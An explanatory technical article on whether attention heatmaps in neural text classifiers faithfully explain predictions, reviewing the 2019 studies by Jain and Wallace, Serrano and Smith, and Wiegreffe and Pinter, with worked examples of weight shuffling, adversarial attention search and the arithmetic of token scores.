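# Alternative attention distributions that leave neural text classifier predictions unchanged

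## Attention in a text classifier and the claim that was tested

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "business" or "world" for a news story. Many neural classifiers built since the mid-2010s contain an attention layer, which gives each word position in the input a non-negative weight. The weights sum to 1, and the classifier bases its output on the weighted average. Researchers often printed the weights as a heatmap over the text, with the strongest colour on the heaviest words, and read the heatmap as an explanation of the classifier's answer. In 2019 several groups tested that reading and found that very different sets of weights, put into the same trained classifier, often leave its output almost unchanged.

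Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, illustrate the finding with a review that calls a film a waste of time. The classifier outputs a 0.01 probability that the review is positive, and a heatmap of the attention weights highlights "waste", which looks sensible. Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights, keeping the review and all the classifier's parameters the same. The new heatmap highlights "was", but the output is still 0.01. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the negative classification. For this review, randomly shuffling the original weights among the words also changed the output very little, by a median of 0.006. The original weights agreed only weakly with a measure of how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word (a rank correlation of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement).

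### From words to a prediction

The classifier first looks up a vector for each word, called its embedding. Jain and Wallace used embeddings of 300 numbers for nearly all their datasets. At this stage, "waste" has the same vector in every review.

An encoder then turns the embeddings into hidden states h_1 to h_T, one for each position. In most of the experiments the encoder is a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM processes the text one word at a time, computing a new vector at each word from the previous vector and the word's embedding. Learned gates control how much of the previous vector's content stays. The bidirectional version runs one LSTM from the first word to the last and another from the last to the first, then joins their two vectors at each position to form h_t.

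So the hidden state above "waste" also contains information about other words. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014), which introduced the form of attention used here, describes each hidden state of its bidirectional encoder as holding information about the whole input, with a strong focus on the words nearby. This mixing of information from other words into a word's hidden state is called contextualisation. A heatmap hides this mixing because it prints each hidden state's weight over a single word.

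The attention layer gives each hidden state a score and converts the scores into weights:

e_t = vᵀ tanh(W₁h_t + W₂Q)

α_t = exp(e_t) / Σ_k exp(e_k)

Training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector v. The function tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1, and the second line (the softmax) makes all the weights positive and sum to 1. This is additive attention, which can be written compactly as α = softmax(vᵀ tanh(W₁h + W₂Q)). Jain and Wallace also tried scaled dot-product attention, which scores a position by h_t·Q/√m, where m is the length of the hidden state, and reported generally comparable results.

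Q is the query, a vector that represents what to look for in the text. In question answering, it is the encoded question. In natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, Jain and Wallace use the encoded second sentence as the query over the words of the first. For translation, Bahdanau and colleagues use the network's state just before it produces the next word, so each output word has its own set of weights.

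A sentiment classifier has one input text and nothing that could serve as a question. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, put a learned vector in the query's place. It starts out random, training adjusts it together with everything else, and they describe it as a fixed query asking "what is the informative word". Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, write out the single-text form with a learned vector c and a constant b:

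α_t = exp(cᵀ tanh(Wh_t + b)) / Σ_k exp(cᵀ tanh(Wh_k + b))

This formula is the earlier one with Q held fixed, since W₂Q is then a constant vector that b can absorb. The score of a position now depends on its own hidden state and on parameters that are the same for every text. Other positions affect the score only through contextualisation. Beyond that, they affect the position's weight only because the weights sum to 1.

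The classifier then forms the weighted sum h_α = Σ α_t h_t, and a linear output layer multiplies it by a learned vector θ. For a binary classifier, the result is a single number z, called the logit, which the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns into a probability.

### Token scores

Both of these steps are linear up to the sigmoid, so their order does not matter. One can take the weighted sum first and multiply by θ afterwards, or multiply each hidden state by θ first:

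z = θ·h_α = θ·(Σ α_t h_t) = Σ α_t (θ·h_t) = Σ α_t s_t

Here s_t = θ·h_t is the token score of position t, which is what the position would contribute to the output if it received all the attention. Many implementations add a bias β to the logit. Because the weights sum to 1, this is the same as adding β to every token score, and nothing below depends on β.

Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, state this identity and call s_t a polarity score. Each score pushes the logit towards the class that matches its sign, in proportion to its attention weight. For example, if a text has three tokens with scores −6, −4 and 0 and attention weights 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the logit is −4.2 − 0.4 + 0 = −4.6, and its sigmoid is about 0.01. The output for the film review above was also 0.01, so the review's token scores, whatever they were, must have a weighted average of roughly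 −4.6 under both heatmaps.

With more than two classes, the output layer has one vector θ per class, so each position has one token score per class, and a softmax over the class logits replaces the sigmoid. The binary case is the most permissive. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) point out in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a binary prediction is a single number, while an average IMDB film review provides 179 numbers to combine into it.

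Like the attention weight, the token score s_t belongs to a hidden state. A strongly negative s_t at "was" doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier has learned anything odd about that word, because the encoder may have carried the sentiment of "waste", or of the whole review, into that position.

### What people had claimed for attention

Attention weights have been interpreted as measures of importance since the mechanism was introduced. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that a weight reflects the importance of a hidden state in generating the next word of a translation, and they plotted the weights to see which source words had mattered for each output word. The plots looked right to anyone who knew English and French. For example, where French reverses the order of "European Economic Area", the largest weights were still on the correct words.

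Yang and colleagues applied the idea to classification. They wrote that attention gives insight into which words and sentences contribute to the decision, and gave examples from restaurant reviews in which words like "delicious" and "amazing" receive high weights. They also compared the weights on single words across many reviews. The weights on "good" cluster near zero in one-star reviews and rise with the rating, while the weights on "bad" show the opposite trend. They concluded that the weights capture importance in context. The evidence shows that the weights vary with sentiment in a way that people find reasonable, but not whether different weights would have changed the output. One of their own comparisons suggests that the weights did not contribute much to accuracy, since replacing attention with a plain average lowered it by between 0.6 and 1.6 percentage points on their six datasets.

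Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Jain and Wallace quote this as a summary of the common view, but they leave out the rest of the sentence, which restricts the claim to tasks that align inputs with outputs, such as translation and summarisation. Sentiment classification is not such a task, and Li and colleagues proposed their own method partly for tasks that attention does not suit. That method removes words or parts of the representation and measures the effect. The quotation therefore supports the common view less than it appears to. Jain and Wallace still include themselves among those who held that view, noting in a footnote that one of them had earlier presented a form of attention as a source of interpretability. Serrano and Smith (2019), in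 *Is Attention Interpretable?*, list further uses of attention, including debugging a system's individual decisions and picking out the important traits of a dataset.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Only the heatmap on "waste" is plausible, but that doesn't show which heatmap is faithful. A classifier could depend on something silly, and then the faithful explanation would look silly too. Similarly, Serrano and Smith still count a model as interpretable when it gives a wrong answer, if the explanation correctly identifies the factors behind that answer.

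Plausibility and faithfulness call for different tests. Testing whether explanations are plausible requires asking people, which none of the three 2019 studies by Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and Wiegreffe and Pinter did. Their experiments test faithfulness by intervening on the model or by comparing attention with other quantities computed from the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention is an explanation depends on whether a person wants plausibility or faithfulness, and that the results do not invalidate earlier work aimed at plausible explanations.

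If attention is faithful, Jain and Wallace expect its weights to correlate with other measures of how much each word matters, such as those based on gradients or on deleting a word. They also expect different attention weights to produce a correspondingly different prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter call these two requirements consistency and exclusivity. If alternative weights do not change the prediction correspondingly, Jain and Wallace regard them as an equally good candidate for the explanation.

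Both requirements can be disputed. Agreement with another measure is only as informative as that measure, and Jain and Wallace say they do not take gradients as the truth about a model. Exclusivity has a larger problem, because a review may contain several phrases that each justify the verdict, and an explanation that names one of them is incomplete but not false. Jain and Wallace concede that several explanations may hold at once, but answer that the model should then highlight all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that people use attention as one explanation, not as the only one. They still call the exclusivity requirement well defined for someone who wants to understand how the model as a whole links inputs to outputs, which is the stricter sense of explanation that Jain and Wallace have in mind.

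Serrano and Smith test a weaker claim, that a heatmap correctly ranks the hidden states entering the attention layer by their effect on the output. Their test does not cover what the encoder did to the words beforehand. They describe this test as the lowest standard that attention might be expected to meet, so a failure would be harder to excuse.

### Measuring change in predictions and in attention

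Showing that attention changed a lot while the prediction barely changed requires a measure of each change. Jain and Wallace use two standard distances, and Wiegreffe and Pinter adopt both.

Prediction change is the total variation distance (TVD) between two output distributions:

TVD(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) = ½ Σ_i |ŷ₁ᵢ − ŷ₂ᵢ|

The sum runs over the classes, and the result lies between 0 and 1. If a binary classifier moves from 0.01 positive and 0.99 negative to 0.04 positive and 0.96 negative, the TVD is ½(0.03 + 0.03) = 0.03. With two classes, the TVD is the change in the probability of either class. A small TVD does not guarantee the same decision. A move from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses the decision with a TVD of 0.02, while a move from 0.01 to 0.40 leaves it unchanged with a TVD of 0.39.

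Attention distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between two attention distributions:

JSD(α₁, α₂) = ½ KL(α₁ ‖ ᾱ) + ½ KL(α₂ ‖ ᾱ), where ᾱ = (α₁ + α₂)/2

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_t p_t ln(p_t / q_t), measures how far one distribution departs from another. For example, swapping the first two weights in a three-word text changes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The midpoint ᾱ is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). Each KL term is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45) + 0 ≈ 0.31, so the JSD, which is the average of the two, is also about 0.31. If each distribution put all its weight on a different word, the JSD would reach its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69. This maximum does not depend on the length of the text.

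The JSD compares weights position by position and does not account for what the words mean. Moving all the weight from "terrible" to "awful" in the same sentence gives a JSD of 0.69, the same as moving it from "terrible" to "the". A high JSD therefore shows that a heatmap would look different, but a person might still draw the same conclusion from it. Serrano and Smith also report JSDs, but between output distributions, so their figures measure changes in prediction and cannot be compared with the attention distances in the other two studies.

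### The datasets and the models

Jain and Wallace use six binary classification datasets that Wiegreffe and Pinter also use, all in English. The last column gives the F1 scores that Jain and Wallace report for their bidirectional LSTM. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

| Dataset | Task | Average length in tokens | Training texts per class | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
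| SST (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | Negative or positive sentence | 19 | 3,034 / 3,321 | 0.81 |
| IMDB | Negative or positive film review | 179 | 12,500 / 12,500 | 0.88 |
| AG News | World or business article | 36 | 30,000 / 30,000 | 0.96 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Baseball or hockey post | 115 | 716 / 710 | 0.94 |
| Diabetes | Hospital record without or with a diabetes code | 1,858 | 6,381 / 1,353 | 0.79 |
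| Anemia | Hospital record of acute or chronic anemia | 2,188 | 1,847 / 3,251 | 0.92 |

The last two come from MIMIC-III, a database of electronic health records, and each text is a hospital discharge summary. These texts are longer than the others, and a few specific terms can be enough to establish that a patient has diabetes, whereas signs of a reviewer's opinion tend to appear throughout a review. Jain and Wallace also used several question-answering and inference datasets and a set of tweets about adverse drug reactions. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the tweet dataset because some of the tweets were no longer available.

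Serrano and Smith used four other datasets: questions from Yahoo Answers in ten topics, and reviews from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon with five or ten possible ratings. Their IMDB dataset has ten classes and an average of 395 words per review. It is different from the IMDB dataset in the table, so IMDB results do not carry over from one study to another.

The three studies also vary the encoder. Jain and Wallace compare the bidirectional LSTM with a convolutional encoder, which combines each word with only a few neighbouring words, and with a simple projection that processes each word separately. Serrano and Smith test recurrent, convolutional and encoder-free versions, some with attention over words and some with a final attention layer over sentences. Wiegreffe and Pinter use a bidirectional LSTM and, as a diagnostic, a small network that processes each word without its context. None of them tested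 a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, which uses many layers of self-attention to add context to each word's representation. Serrano and Smith list such models among the limits of their study and note that they could behave differently.

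## Shuffling and replacing the attention weights of a trained classifier

The second heatmap for the film review, which highlights "was", came from an experiment that Jain and Wallace ran on all their datasets. In a companion experiment, they shuffled the original weights at random. In both experiments, they ran a trained classifier on a text once and kept the encoder's hidden states. They then changed only the attention weights and used the output layer to compute a new prediction from the same hidden states, without further training.

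The experiments keep the hidden states fixed, so they can test whether the prediction depends on the weights in the heatmap but not whether it depends on a particular word. Even if the new weights give "waste" almost no attention, the encoder has still processed it, and the hidden states of other words may carry some of its content. Deleting "waste" from the review would remove that content too, but changing its weight does not.

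All results come from test texts, which the classifiers had not seen in training. The test sets for the binary classification tasks range from 334 newsgroup posts to 4,356 film reviews.

### Shuffling the weights

For each text, Jain and Wallace follow this procedure:

1. Run the encoder and the attention layer to get the hidden states h and the original attention weights, written α̂. Compute the original prediction ŷ.
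2. Reassign the weights in α̂ to positions at random. Compute a new prediction from this permuted attention and the same h.
3. Record the TVD between the new prediction and ŷ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 100 TVDs, and take their median.

Permuted attention contains the same weights as the original. If the original heatmap has one dark word and many pale ones, so does every shuffled version, but the dark word is usually a different one. In a text of T words, the largest weight returns to its original position in about one of every T shuffles. That is about 5% of shuffles for a 19-word sentence, the average length in SST, and less than 1% for an IMDB review of average length.

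A small example shows what the median captures. Take the three-token text from earlier, which has token scores −6, −4 and 0, and attention weights 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Three weights have only six possible orders, so there is no need to sample:

| Weights on the three tokens | Logit | Probability of positive | TVD from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 (original) | −4.6 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | −5.0 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
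| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | −4.0 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | −3.4 | 0.032 | 0.022 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | −1.6 | 0.168 | 0.158 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | −1.4 | 0.198 | 0.188 |

Moving the largest weight to the second token makes little difference, because that token also has a strongly negative score. Moving it to the third token raises the probability of "positive" to between 0.17 and 0.20. These two larger changes raise the mean TVD to 0.063, but the median is only 0.015. A small median therefore means that at least half of the shuffles barely changed the prediction, though some of the others may have changed it a lot. In this example, the classifier would still label the text negative under all six orders.

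### Dominant weights and small changes

If a text's original attention weights are nearly equal, shuffling them changes little, so a small median is unsurprising. Jain and Wallace therefore plot each text's median TVD against the largest weight in its original attention distribution. The horizontal axis is the median TVD, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis sorts the texts into four bands by their largest weight: below 0.25, from 0.25 to 0.5, from 0.5 to 0.75, and above 0.75. Within each band, the plot shows how the medians are spread, with separate colours for texts that the classifier labelled positive and negative.

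The lowest band is hard to interpret because it can include both texts with almost even attention and texts in which five words hold nearly all of it. The highest band is much more informative. One word holds at least three quarters of the attention and would stand out almost alone in a heatmap. A shuffle usually moves that weight to another word and leaves the original word with at most a quarter. If the prediction depended on attention to that word, the medians in this band should be large.

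Shuffling the attention weights often changes the classifier's output only slightly. Jain and Wallace report that this holds even for many texts in which one weight is large. They point out that a heatmap of such a text would suggest that a few words explain the prediction.

A random shuffle is equally likely to put the largest weight on any position. So if that weight holds most of the attention and the median change in the prediction is still small, the weight can move to roughly half the positions in the text with little effect on the prediction. This can happen because many hidden states have similar token scores, or because the output is so close to 0 or 1 that a change in the logit barely affects it.

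Jain and Wallace do not report the share of texts that behave this way. They present the shuffling results in plots, without a table, and describe them in words such as "many". The plots show that the pattern is common, but not how often a heatmap on a given dataset would mislead someone.

### Searching for the most different weights

Shuffling only rearranges the weights that the classifier produced, and some arrangements differ little from the original. Jain and Wallace therefore also searched directly for attention weights that differ as much as possible from the original ones but leave the prediction nearly unchanged. They call these weights adversarial attention, which is per-instance here because they ran a separate search for each text.

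The search looks for k distributions at once, α⁽¹⁾ to α⁽ᵏ⁾, by solving this problem:

maximise f = Σ_i JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α̂) + (1/(k(k−1))) Σ_{i<j} JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

subject to TVD(ŷ(x, α⁽ⁱ⁾), ŷ(x, α̂)) ≤ ε for every i

Here ŷ(x, α) is the prediction for text x under the weights α. The first term rewards distance from the original weights. The second rewards distance between the new distributions, so that the search does not return the same one k times. The second term has much less effect. There are k(k−1)/2 pairs, so it equals half the average distance between pairs and is at most about 0.35, while each distribution can contribute up to 0.69 to the first term.

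The constraint limits how much the prediction may change. Jain and Wallace chose ε = 0.01 for text classification. In a binary task, this lets the probability of "positive" move by at most one percentage point, so the decision can change only if the probability was within a point of 0.5. For question answering they chose ε = 0.05, because there are more possible answers and many small changes can add up. For instance, if the probabilities of 50 answers each change by 0.002, the TVD is 0.05.

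A hard constraint is awkward for the methods that people normally use to train neural networks, which follow gradients. Jain and Wallace therefore replaced it with a penalty and used Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, to maximise

f − (λ/k) Σ_i max(0, TVD(ŷ(x, α⁽ⁱ⁾), ŷ(x, α̂)) − ε), with λ = 500.

The paper prints a plus sign before the penalty, but the formula makes sense only with a minus, because with a plus, changing the prediction would raise the score. The penalty is zero as long as the change stays within ε, and it rises steeply beyond that. With k = 5, for example, one distribution that exceeds ε by 0.01 lowers the score by 1, which is more than the 0.69 it could add by being as far as possible from the original.

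Even a steep penalty cannot guarantee that every distribution respects the limit, so a last step discards those that exceed it. The score for the text is the largest distance among the rest:

ε-max JSD = max_i 1[TVD_i ≤ ε] · JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α̂)

TVD_i is the prediction change under the i-th distribution. The factor 1[TVD_i ≤ ε] is 1 if that change is at most ε and 0 otherwise, so a text scores 0 if no distribution keeps the change within ε.

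In the three-token text, the original probability is 0.010, so an alternative may raise it to at most 0.020. Putting all the weight on the third token would give 0.5, far above the limit, but putting it all on the second token gives 0.018, which is allowed. No permitted distribution is further from the original, so the ε-max JSD of this text is the JSD between these two distributions, 0.53, even though the heatmap has moved from one token to another that originally had only a tenth of the attention.

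A high score proves that a very different distribution exists, because the search has found one, but a low score may mean either that none exists or that the optimiser missed it. The score is the best of k attempts, so a larger k can raise it but not lower it. Jain and Wallace do not state in the paper which k they used.

They also suggest reporting the score next to a heatmap, to show how far the weights could have moved without changing the output by more than ε. A high value would be a reason not to infer much from the colours.

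### How far the weights can move

Jain and Wallace plot the scores as histograms running from 0 to the maximum of 0.69. Many of the scores fall towards the upper end. They conclude that for a significant number of texts, very different attention weights give essentially the same output. As with shuffling, they do not give the percentages.

Suppose an alternative leaves part of the attention where it was and moves the rest onto words that previously had none. The JSD is then 0.69 times the share that moved, so moving half the attention gives 0.35 and moving nine tenths gives 0.62. A score close to 0.69 therefore means that almost none of the original heatmap remains.

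A high JSD is less striking if the original attention was nearly even. The JSD between perfectly even attention and attention placed entirely on one word is 0.59 in a text of 19 words and 0.68 in a text of 179 words. The heatmap has changed, but the original didn't highlight any particular word, so readers would not have drawn a conclusion from it that the alternative could overturn.

The relation between the score and the largest original weight therefore matters here too. When one word dominates the heatmap, the prediction comes mostly from a single hidden state, and an alternative distribution has to produce the same output from the others. Jain and Wallace find that such heatmaps tend to be harder to replace, but the trend is weak. In all their datasets, many texts have one word with a high weight, yet a very different distribution still gives effectively the same output. They consider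 such a heatmap misleading if it implies that a particular set of words was mainly responsible for the prediction.

The two experiments complement each other. The search alone could be finding rare, finely balanced combinations of weights, but the shuffling results show that for many texts a random rearrangement is enough to preserve the prediction. The search is still needed to show how different the weights can become, because shuffling only reorders the original weights.

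### Examples of replaced weights

The paper's appendix shows one pair of heatmaps for each of eight datasets, with the difference in output between the original and the adversarial weights. The differences range from 0.001 to 0.006. They had to be small because the search rejects anything above ε. The pairs illustrate how much the highlighting can change within that limit.

Jain and Wallace take one example from SST, a sentence about a film by Reggio. It begins by saying he "falls victim" to relying on the technology he scorns and ends by calling the result a "meandering inarticulate and ultimately disappointing film". The output difference for this sentence is 0.005. The difference is 0.006 for the AG News example, which reports that General Motors and DaimlerChrysler are teaming up to develop hybrid vehicles. The smallest difference, 0.001, is for a newsgroup post about baseball statistics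 that mentions "baserunning" and "runs created" twice each.

Each of these texts contains more than one word that indicates the correct label. Any one of "disappointing", "meandering" or "inarticulate" would be enough to identify the first as negative. Either company name suggests business news, as does "automakers". An alternative heatmap could therefore differ greatly from the original and still highlight relevant words.

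This appears to happen in the question-answering example from CNN. The dataset replaces names with codes, and the task is to find which code belongs in a question about an education minister who visited a shop. The original and adversarial highlighting appear to fall on different mentions of the minister's code, with an output difference of 0.005. These count as two unrelated positions in the JSD, but most people would call them the same explanation because both heatmaps highlight the same person, who is also the correct answer.

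The film review in which attention moves from "waste" to "was" is a better example for Jain and Wallace's argument, because nobody would accept "was" as a second reason to call a review negative. Their histograms do not distinguish a switch between two good reasons from a switch to a word that explains nothing, since either can produce a score of 0.69.

### The exception: patients with diabetes

For one group of texts, the results are what we would expect if attention heatmaps explained predictions. When the Diabetes classifier predicts that a patient's record has the diabetes code, shuffling the weights changes the output a great deal. Distant alternatives are also hard to find for these records, so their ε-max JSD is low. When the classifier predicts that the code is absent, the search finds distant alternatives easily, as on most other datasets.

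Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words, such as "diabetic", that are almost conclusive on their own. If these words are missing or receive too little attention, the predicted probability falls considerably.

An example with invented numbers shows how this would produce both results. Suppose "diabetic" has a token score of +10, every other word in the summary has a score of −3, and the original attention on "diabetic" is 0.8. The logit is 8 − 0.6 = 7.4, and the probability of diabetes is 0.999. The average summary has 1,858 tokens, so a shuffle will almost always move the large weight to another word. The logit then drops to about −3 and the probability to about 0.05, a change of 0.95. To keep the probability within 0.01 of the original, the search must leave at least 0.58 of the attention on "diabetic", which limits the JSD to about 0.22.

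In a summary without the word, every token has a score of −3, so any attention distribution gives a probability of 0.05. Shuffling the weights does not change the prediction, and the search can put the weight on any token. No single word establishes that a patient does not have diabetes, so the classifier does not have to attend to any particular token.

Jain and Wallace offer their explanation as a conjecture, but it fits the difference between the two classes well. The low scores also suggest that the encoder kept the evidence in a few positions. If the hidden states of many other words had taken on the content of "diabetic", the search could have moved the weight to those positions, but it mostly could not. Evidence staying in a few positions seems more plausible in a text of nearly 2,000 tokens than in a sentence of 19.

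The exception covers only the 319 of 1,614 summaries in the Diabetes test set that have the code, and Jain and Wallace stress that this behaviour is not the rule. It is still a useful check on the method, because it shows that both experiments can come out in favour of attention. If every text had produced small changes in prediction and distant alternative attention distributions, we could not have ruled out that the procedure always gives that result.

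The outcome also depends on the task, as well as on the attention layer. The Diabetes classifier uses the same kind of encoder and attention as the others, but its result differs between the two predicted classes. Jain and Wallace ran the same tests on question answering and language inference, where other studies later found that disturbing the attention can reduce accuracy much more.

### What follows from an alternative heatmap

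If very different weights give the same output, the original heatmap is not the only one compatible with that output. Jain and Wallace conclude that we cannot say the model made a prediction because it attended to its input in a specific way. The experiments support this conclusion for the texts in which the search succeeded.

Stronger conclusions need more argument, and the paper's wording varies between versions. In the conference proceedings, Jain and Wallace write that if alternative weights do not correspondingly change the output, the original weights are not a unique explanation. In another version, they write that it is then hard to argue that the original weights provide a meaningful explanation at all. They also write in the proceedings that alternative weights often have "no effect" on the output, but in the other version that they often have "modest effects". "Modest effects"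 describes the evidence better, since the search allows changes of up to 0.01 and the median in the shuffling experiment does not rule out larger ones.

An attention distribution that is not unique may still be meaningful when a review contains several phrases that each justify the predicted label. If the classifier puts nearly all its attention on one of them, the original heatmap correctly shows which hidden state supplied most of the logit, even if another phrase could have taken its place. Replacing the weights without changing the prediction shows that attention to the first phrase was not necessary, but it does not show that this attention played no part.

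Jain and Wallace would want a model to highlight every plausible explanation, but they grant that someone else may reasonably be satisfied with a sufficient one, which gives enough evidence to justify the output without listing all of it. They add that this may be acceptable in some situations and a problem in others. One good reason could satisfy a doctor who wants to check that a diagnosis has some basis in the record, but not someone who wants to know whether the classifier also relies on an irrelevant detail.

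In the review with "waste" and "was", the encoder may well have carried the sentiment of "waste" into the hidden state at "was", so that both heatmaps draw on the same evidence. This would not justify trusting the original heatmap, because the hidden state at "waste" may equally contain information from other words. Jain and Wallace similarly write that their results should not be very surprising, given that an encoder can combine its inputs in arbitrary ways.

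Both experiments bypass the attention layer's own computation and insert weights from outside. Jain and Wallace also concede that the adversarial weights may be unlikely under the attention layer's parameters, but they do not measure how unlikely. Strictly speaking, a trained attention layer produces exactly one distribution for a given text, so the classifier would never produce the alternative weights, whether adversarial or shuffled, for that text. Wiegreffe and Pinter made this their main objection, and they tested whether a complete model could learn to produce such weights by itself.

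How much these experiments matter depends on what someone wants to learn from the heatmap. The output layer accepts any set of weights, and the experiments correctly show how it responds to them. This is what someone needs to know to tell whether different attention would have changed the output, wherever the weights came from. Weights that the trained classifier can never produce are less relevant to understanding how it behaves as a whole.

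Jain and Wallace also limit their claims to the kinds of models and tasks they tested. They used only a few forms of attention and note that others, such as hard or sparse attention, might lead to different conclusions. Hard or sparse attention selects a small part of the input and ignores the rest, so the selected part must be responsible for the output. This holds for words only if the classifier has no other access to the unselected words. If selection happens after a bidirectional LSTM, the selected hidden states may still contain information from the whole text.

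## Why many attention distributions give the same prediction

The output layer uses the attention weights only to average the token scores: z = Σ α_t s_t. Many sets of weights give the same average, so part of what Jain and Wallace found follows from arithmetic and would hold for any classifier of this kind. How much those weights can differ depends on the text's token scores.

### Counting the distributions that keep a prediction

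Because the weights sum to 1, any T−1 of them determine the remaining one, so the possible distributions over T words form a set of dimension T−1. With three words, the set is a triangle, and each corner is a distribution with all the attention on one word.

Keeping the prediction that the original weights α̂ gave adds one equation:

Σ α_t s_t = Σ α̂_t s_t

Unless all the token scores are equal, this equation removes exactly one dimension. The softmax makes every original weight positive, so each can be raised or lowered slightly. The distributions that leave a binary prediction exactly unchanged therefore form a set of dimension T−2, which is 177 for a 179-word review.

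In the earlier three-token text, with scores −6, −4 and 0, this set is a line across the triangle. Every distribution on it, from (0.3, 0.7, 0) to (0.77, 0, 0.23), gives the same logit as the original weights, (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). Moving from the original weights to (0.3, 0.7, 0) raises the second token's attention from 0.1 to 0.7 without changing the output.

With K classes there are K logits, but adding the same number to all of them does not change the softmax output. The prediction therefore fixes only the K−1 differences between them, which in general leaves a set of attention distributions of dimension T−K. Extra classes make little difference in long texts. Serrano and Smith's ten-class film reviews average 395 words, and at that length the dimension is still 385.

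The set of attention distributions that give the same prediction can have many dimensions and still be small. Suppose one word has the lowest token score in the text, s_min, and every other score is at least g higher. Moving attention from this word to others raises the logit by at least g per unit of attention, so any distribution with logit z can give the other words at most (z − s_min)/g in total. If the original attention is almost entirely on the lowest-scoring word, z is close to s_min and the other words can get very little attention. The same argument applies to a word whose score is the highest by at least g.

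In the invented diabetes record from earlier, for example, all words except "diabetic" have the same score, so "diabetic" must keep exactly 0.8 of the attention to leave the logit unchanged. The remaining 0.2 can move freely among the other 1,857 tokens, so the set has dimension 1,856. But the JSD from the original cannot exceed 0.14, and "diabetic" remains the darkest word in the heatmap. The dimension alone is therefore not evidence against a particular heatmap. It is just as high for records where attention passed Jain and Wallace's tests as for reviews where it failed.

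### A bound on the change in the logit

Suppose new weights α′ replace α. The logit changes by Σ (α′_t − α_t) s_t. Both sets of weights sum to 1, so the total increase at some words equals the total decrease at others. Call this amount D:

D = ½ Σ |α′_t − α_t|

D is the total variation distance between the two attention distributions, or simply the share of the attention that moved. The words that gain attention add at most D·s_max to the logit, where s_max is the highest token score. The words that lose attention take away at least D·s_min. The logit can therefore rise by at most D(s_max − s_min), and swapping the roles of α and α′ shows that it cannot fall by more than that either:

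|z′ − z| ≤ D (s_max − s_min)

The change reaches this limit when all the moved attention goes from a word with the lowest score to a word with the highest. Since D is at most 1, changing the attention can't move the logit by more than the range of the token scores. The sigmoid's slope is at most ¼, so the probability changes by at most a quarter of the bound on the logit. If all the hidden states in a text have similar token scores, attention has almost no effect on the output, even if the heatmap shows a single dark word.

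The bound also works in reverse. If new weights move a logit by 5, the text must contain token scores at least 5 apart.

### Outputs close to 0 or 1

Jain and Wallace's search limits the change in the predicted probability. The sigmoid is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends, so the same limit allows very different changes in the logit, depending on the original output. With a limit of ε = 0.01, an output of 0.50 allows logits from −0.04 to 0.04, and an output of 0.10 allows logits from −2.31 to −2.09. An output of 0.01 allows any probability up to 0.02, so every logit below about −3.9 counts as equivalent, even −50.

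This flattening, called saturation, makes alternative attention distributions easy to find for confident predictions, regardless of what the attention layer contributes. For example, if the model outputs 0.01 for a text and all the token scores are below −3.9, every attention distribution passes the test.

Training encourages confident predictions. Sun and Lu train with the usual loss, −log σ(yz), where z is the logit and y is +1 or −1 for the correct class. This loss keeps falling as the logit moves further to the correct side, even after the prediction is correct. Measuring the change in the logit as well as in the probability would distinguish texts in which attention makes no difference from texts in which it changes the logit but saturation keeps the probability nearly constant.

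### Shuffling as a comparison with plain averaging

Over all possible shuffles, each word receives each weight equally often, so its average weight is 1/T. The average logit over all shuffles is therefore s̄, the plain mean of the token scores. The variance of the logit is:

(Σ α_t² − 1/T) · Σ (s_t − s̄)² / (T−1)

The first factor measures how uneven the attention is. It is 0 if all the weights are equal, and it reaches 1 − 1/T if one token has all the attention. The second factor measures how much the token scores differ. Shuffling changes the logit much only if both factors are large.

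The original logit differs from the shuffled average by Σ (α_t − 1/T)(s_t − s̄). This sum is far from zero when the attention layer gives large weights to words whose scores lie on one side of the mean. Shuffling therefore compares the learned weights with uniform weights, plus some random variation. A small median change shows that a plain average of the same hidden states would often have given nearly the same prediction.

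Accuracy figures from Vashishth and colleagues fit this. They took trained classifiers with additive attention and changed the weights only at test time. Equal weights lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on SST, 6.3 on IMDB, 0.7 on AG News and 6.3 on Yelp reviews. Shuffled weights lowered it by similar amounts: 1.7, 5.1, 0.9 and 7.8 points. IMDB has two classes, so a 5.1-point drop means that shuffling reversed the decision on at least 5.1% of the reviews, which is more than one might expect from the small medians in Jain and Wallace's plots.

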